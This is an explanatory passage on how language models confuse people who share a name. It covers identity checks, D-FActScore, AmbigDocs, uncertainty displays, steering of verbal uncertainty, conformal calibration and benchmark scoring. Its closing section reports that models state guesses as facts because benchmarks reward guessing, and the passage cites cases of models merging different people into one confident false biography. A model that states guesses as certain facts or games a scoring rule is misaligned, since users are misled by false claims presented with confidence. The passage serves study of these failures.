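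| Konrad died in 2016 and Ilse did not | The first name makes a difference, though the answer about Ilse may still be wrong |

The first result is the most informative, because Oda Tarnowick is an invented person and cannot have died. In the second, the claim could be true of both chemists, since two people with the same surname can die in the same year. Changing the first name can also change the gender, country and generation it suggests, and any of these could affect the answer. An invented name may also belong to a real person whom the checker failed to find.

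### Whether the claims fit one life

The fourth test is to collect everything the model claims about Ilse, arrange it by date and look for contradictions. If she supposedly died in 2016 but started a job in 2019, at least one claim is false or is about somebody else. Asking about her education, jobs and publications in separate conversations makes the test more useful, because within one conversation the model may adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.

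*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) includes an example that this test would catch. Asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate, Llama 2 7B answered that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The dates in the 1800s are Felix Grundy's, and those in the 1900s are Joseph R. Grundy's.

Other merged lives look plausible. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports a biography in which Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is a swimmer's and the death year is an American football figure's. A man can die at 34, so the dates don't reveal the error. Another biography in the paper combined three men called John Hemming into a historian of the Incas who had studied nuclear physics at Oxford, which is unusual but not contradictory.

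The false report of Ilse's death would pass too if the model said nothing about her life after 2016. But a true biography can seem contradictory because journals publish papers after an author's death. The checker should treat a contradiction as a reason to look at the sources, not as proof of a merger.

### Whether the source names this person

In the fifth test, the checker traces each claim to a source and identifies the person the source is about. It is the only one of the five tests that can establish that a claim is true, but it fails if the checker confirms only that some source supports each claim.

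Chiang and Lee showed this with FActScore, which checks each claim separately. Every claim in the Hanley biography is true of one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography scores 100 per cent even though no such man existed. Citation recall, which measures whether the cited documents support a text, has the same flaw. A citation to Konrad's obituary supports the sentence "Tarnowick died in 2016" even when the sentence appears in a biography of Ilse.

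Their revised score, D-FActScore, keeps the claims together:

1. Split the biography into separate claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. Find the real person who best matches each group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that person's page alone.

The score is still the share of claims that the source supports. Suppose an answer about Ilse claims that she is a chemist, studied in Graz, runs a laboratory and died in 2016. All four claims pass if any page about a Tarnowick counts as a source, but the claim about her death fails if only Ilse's page counts.

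Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people in Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. Language models wrote a biography for each name from five passages found by a search, which often covered more than one of these people. Human annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | Claims supported by any page | Claims supported by one person's page | Individuals a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
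|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies nearly always read as if they were about one person, but they drew on facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama beat Tulu on the old score because it copied sentences accurately from the passages, but fell behind on the new one because it mixed up the people in those passages. ChatGPT more often wrote a separate account of each person. When GPT-3.5 models replaced humans for the grouping and checking, the ranking stayed the same but Llama's score rose to 86.4 per cent, so the automatic version misses some cases where the model merged different people.

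Step 3 can match the answer to the wrong person in Ilse's case. The people in this test shared a full name and the request fitted all of them, so whichever person matched best was acceptable. But suppose an answer about Ilse claims that she is a chemist, studied in Leiden, runs a laboratory and died in 2016. Three of these claims fit Konrad and only two fit Ilse, so the checker would choose Konrad's page and mark the claim about her death as correct. A checker who knows whom the question was about should skip the matching and use that person's page, however badly the answer fits it.

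Lee and colleagues studied the same difficulty with short answers. They built 36,098 questions about names that several people, places or things share, and supplied documents about the different bearers of each name. They sort the answers into five types, which would look like this for the two chemists:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | Konrad Tarnowick died in 2016, and Ilse Tarnowick is still working |
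| Partial | Konrad Tarnowick died in 2016 |
| Ambiguous | Tarnowick died in 2016 |
| Merged | Tarnowick ran a laboratory until his death in 2016 |
| None | The documents do not say |

They consider merged answers the most harmful. GPT-4 did best of the five models they tested. It gave complete answers to only about 38 per cent of the questions, or 58 per cent when shown two worked examples. The models did much better with a single relevant document, so most of the difficulty came from keeping the namesakes apart. These models date from 2023, and current ones may do better. The false reports about Ashley MacIsaac and Dave Barry show that widely used search features still made this kind of mistake in 2025.

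The automatic scoring in *AmbigDocs* would miss an answer that swaps facts between two people. It checks whether each name and each fact appears somewhere in the answer, but not whether they belong together. "Ilse Tarnowick died in 2016, and Konrad Tarnowick is still working" would therefore count as complete. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this loophole in a related measure and found no such answer among the 600 they read. A checker who confirms only that both first names appear in the sources would also miss the error about Ilse.

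The fifth test is easier than usual on Wikipedia, because each person there has a separate page. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student without a Wikipedia page. A checker might find a LinkedIn profile and several academic profiles under the student's name, but would need a link between them, such as a shared homepage, to know they belong to one person. For Ilse, a source should give her full name and at least one other detail that fits her and not Konrad, such as her studies in Graz. An obituary saying only that "Dr Tarnowick, the chemist" died in 2016 can't support the claim about Ilse, however reliable the newspaper is.

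## Telling the reader what the model is unsure about

The person who asked needs to know about any doubt over the fact. The answer can leave out the uncertainty between "died" and "passed away", which accounts for most of the entropy in Ilse's case but makes no difference to them.

### Three versions of the answer

Suppose the identity tests gave a suspicious result, such as the same year of death for an invented Oda Tarnowick. The checker could still word the reply in very different ways:

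| Reply | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Ilse Tarnowick died in 2016. | Accept it, or check it with no idea what might be wrong |
| I may be mistaken, but I think Ilse Tarnowick died in 2016. | Take more care, still with no idea what to check |
| A chemist called Tarnowick died in 2016, but I can't confirm that it was Ilse. She may be alive. | Look for the first name in the obituary, and for recent work by Ilse |

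A reader who acts on the vague hedge will probably search for Tarnowick and 2016, find Konrad's obituary and stop doubting. A hedge on the whole reply also casts doubt on any correct details in it, such as where Ilse studied. The last version limits the doubt to her identity and her death, and keeps the true part.

The model's probabilities alone would not lead to that version, because the death has a probability of 0.96. Only an identity test or a search that finds two chemists would give the system a reason to hedge. If it added the same warning to every name with a namesake, the warning would appear on many correct answers, including the one about Konrad, and readers would probably learn to skip it. When the question gives only a surname, asking which person the user means is better than any hedge.

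### Uncertainty marks on the screen

Some systems display uncertainty beside the answer instead of putting it into words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three such displays on 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine and nearly all of whom had a degree. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of a response to each that GPT-4o mini had produced in advance. Four of the eight responses were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before they decided.

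Four groups of 48 read the same responses with different displays:

- no uncertainty information
- one percentage and a bar for the whole response
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each
- red shading on single words, darker where the uncertainty was higher

The percentages for the response and the arguments came from asking the model how uncertain it was. The shading used token probabilities, with a word's uncertainty equal to 1 minus its probability.

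| Display | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole response | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading single words raised agreement with the AI from 82.7 to 88.6 per cent when the AI was right and from 51.7 to 57.3 per cent when it was wrong. Half of the AI's responses were wrong, so the gain and loss in correct answers roughly cancelled out. The other two displays left agreement about the same but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. No display significantly changed how many questions people got right.

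People who saw the reasoning diagram also checked less on their own. They searched the web on 25 per cent of the questions, against 34 per cent in the group with no uncertainty information. They clicked on fewer links too, but the paper gives conflicting figures for this, with 32 per cent overall but 12 per cent when the AI was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that readers who see a few words shaded red may take the unmarked ones as reliable. In "She passed away in 2016", the shading would show an uncertainty of 65 per cent on "passed" and none on the year, so the date would look certain even though it belongs to Konrad. The true answer, "She is still working", would look worse, because "is" would have an uncertainty of 96 per cent, the darkest red in either sentence.

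Shading words only for uncertainty about meaning would remove the misleading mark. Claim-conditioned probability, which adds up the alternatives that keep the meaning, gives "passed" an uncertainty of only 0.04. But the false sentence would then have almost no shading, which could reassure the reader even more. A useful display would mark "Ilse" and "passed away" together as one doubtful claim, and it would need the identity tests to detect that doubt.

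None of the study's displays grouped words by meaning or singled out names, and its questions were about medicine, not people. The displays also differed in appearance and in where their numbers came from, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences in results. The researchers compared about a dozen outcomes, so a single difference at the 5 per cent level, like the one in agreement, could be due to chance. The questions were so hard that checking often failed, and one participant who reported verifying answers carefully still got half of them wrong. It is usually easier to look up whether a chemist is alive, so a mark that sent readers to a source might help more with that kind of question.

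### How sure a model sounds

A model can also express doubt in its own words. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared how unsure models sound with how much their answers vary in meaning. They define verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth?" is more uncertain than "It's Bournemouth!" They had Llama 3.1 70B rate how decisive each answer sounded. On a sample of 50 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.80 with the average rating of four of the researchers.

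They measured variation in meaning as the semantic entropy of ten answers to each question. In Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with verbal uncertainty was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (real search queries) and 0.05 on PopQA (questions drawn from the Wikidata database). Part of the mismatch on PopQA is an artefact of refusals. The model declined 31 per cent of those questions in every sample, and ten refusals count as a single meaning, so their entropy is low even though they express a lot of doubt. The mismatch that matters to readers is the reverse, where false answers vary from sample to sample but sound certain each time.

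To find where the model represents this doubt, Ji and colleagues collected the questions that had produced its most and least hedged answers. They averaged the model's internal state at the last token of the questions in each group and subtracted the average for the least hedged group from the average for the most hedged. The result, r, is a direction in the space of internal states, computed separately for each layer. Adding a multiple of r to the state made the answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets of questions.

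They then used it on answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors, changing the internal state h to

h + α r

where α is the semantic uncertainty minus the verbal uncertainty, after rescaling the entropy to run from 0 to 1. If the model already sounds at least as unsure as its answers are varied, α is 0. These are the average percentages over the three question sets, before and after the change:

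| Model | Confident errors | All errors | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell by about 30 per cent on average, but no model gave more correct answers than before. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. On balance, 6.7 points of these became refusals and 3.4 points became hedged errors. Correct answers also fell by 2.1 points, replaced by refusals.

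Some of the benefit had little to do with the direction itself. On TriviaQA, the real direction reduced this model's confident errors from 23.3 to 19.0 per cent, and a random direction of the same strength reduced them to 20.1. The real direction was clearly better than the random one on the other two sets, with 26.2 against 35.2 per cent on NQ-Open and 21.6 against 28.8 on PopQA.

The method would not change the answer about Ilse's death. Ji and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which would discard "is" after "She", so all ten answers would report her death, and both the entropy and α would be 0. Her birth year has four competing answers, with an entropy of 1.99 bits. The maximum for ten answers is 3.32 bits, so if the scale runs from 0 to that maximum, α could reach 0.60 and the answer might read "possibly 1958".

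The paper's appendix includes a real error of the first kind. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama 3.1 8B treated "a third" as 3 and repeatedly answered 6 instead of two-thirds. The entropy was 0, so the method would leave that answer just as assertive. Even when the method works, it adjusts the tone of a whole short answer, so the reader gets a vague hedge rather than one about the person's identity.

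### Making the claim less specific

A model can also express doubt by claiming less. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, replace a precise claim with a vaguer one until it is reliable enough:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group them by meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others, those closest in meaning first, to form larger and larger sets.
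3. Have a language model write one claim for each set that covers the answers in it and, as far as possible, no others.
4. Use questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 samples a claim has to cover to reach a chosen accuracy.

The last step comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use cases with known answers to set a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and it applies to the average over similar questions, so any particular claim can still be false.

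When Llama 3 8B supplied the answers, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, both on SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions, and on Natural Questions. So the claims were not much vaguer than the target required. Jiang and colleagues also state that their small model beats GPT-4o on SimpleQA. That comparison is unfair, because they changed the marking to accept vaguer answers, while GPT-4o's score of 38.2 per cent was for specific answers.

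They also trained a model to rewrite claims directly to match a requested level of confidence. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it kept the full date when asked for a guess and only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which conveys almost nothing.

For Ilse's birth year, the method could produce "between 1958 and 1966", which would be useful if one of the model's four years is right. It does not help with her death. "She died in 2016" already covers about 96 of 100 samples, so the method would probably leave it unchanged. "She died in the 2010s" would be just as false, because the model is attributing Konrad's death, which was in 2016, to Ilse.

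The claim would have to be vaguer about something else to be true. "A chemist called Tarnowick died in 2016" is true, but the method builds its claims only from the sampled answers, which are all about Ilse. If the required coverage were above 96, the method would also have to include the remaining answer and write something like "she has died or is still working", from which a reader would learn very little.

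### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep stating guesses as facts partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. If 1958 has a 0.30 chance of being Ilse's birth year, that guess earns 0.30 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to favour those that guess.

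Of ten popular benchmarks examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular evaluations still mark answers as simply right or wrong. They mention one recent exception, a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

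They propose stating the penalty in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Its expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and guessing 1958 would lose 1.80 points on average. Declining would be better.

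The penalty does much less to prevent a confident error. If the model uses its 0.96 on Ilse's death as the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is 0.84 points, and still 0.60 when an error loses 9 points. It would therefore answer, get it wrong and lose points. A further step, training on such scores, might make a model more cautious about little-known people in general.

The 2026 article tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, and declined if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, so ordinary scoring would discourage developers from using it. The researchers then stated the scoring in the prompt, offering 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points for declining, which creates the same incentives as penalties of 1,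 3 or 9 points for an error. The safeguard raised every model's score at each of these rewards. It also raised every score when declining earned nothing, but in that case the models chose the better of their two answers instead of declining, so the result isn't evidence for abstention. Without the safeguard, all four models scored lower at the two larger rewards than they would have by declining every question.

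Two answers would disagree on Ilse's birth year about three times in four, and the model would decline to give it. But both would report her death 92 per cent of the time, and the safeguard would allow that claim.

One objection is that the argument identifies an incentive to guess but doesn't measure how strongly it affects models. GPT-5-mini often declines SimpleQA questions, although it gets no credit for doing so. The older o4-mini answers nearly all of them, gets more than three-quarters wrong, and still has slightly higher accuracy. This shows that accuracy can be misleading, but also that OpenAI released a more cautious model while the usual scores still favoured guessing.

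Others concern the proposed scoring. The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm it would do, which varies between users. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating them at least makes the marking fair. They also acknowledge that their framework can't judge an answer that is wrong only because the user meant something else, and that "correct", "wrong" and "don't know" are too few categories. A reply can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. "A chemist called Tarnowick died in 2016, but I can't confirm that it was Ilse" is the most useful of the three replies about her, but a marker with only those categories would probably have to count it as "don't know".
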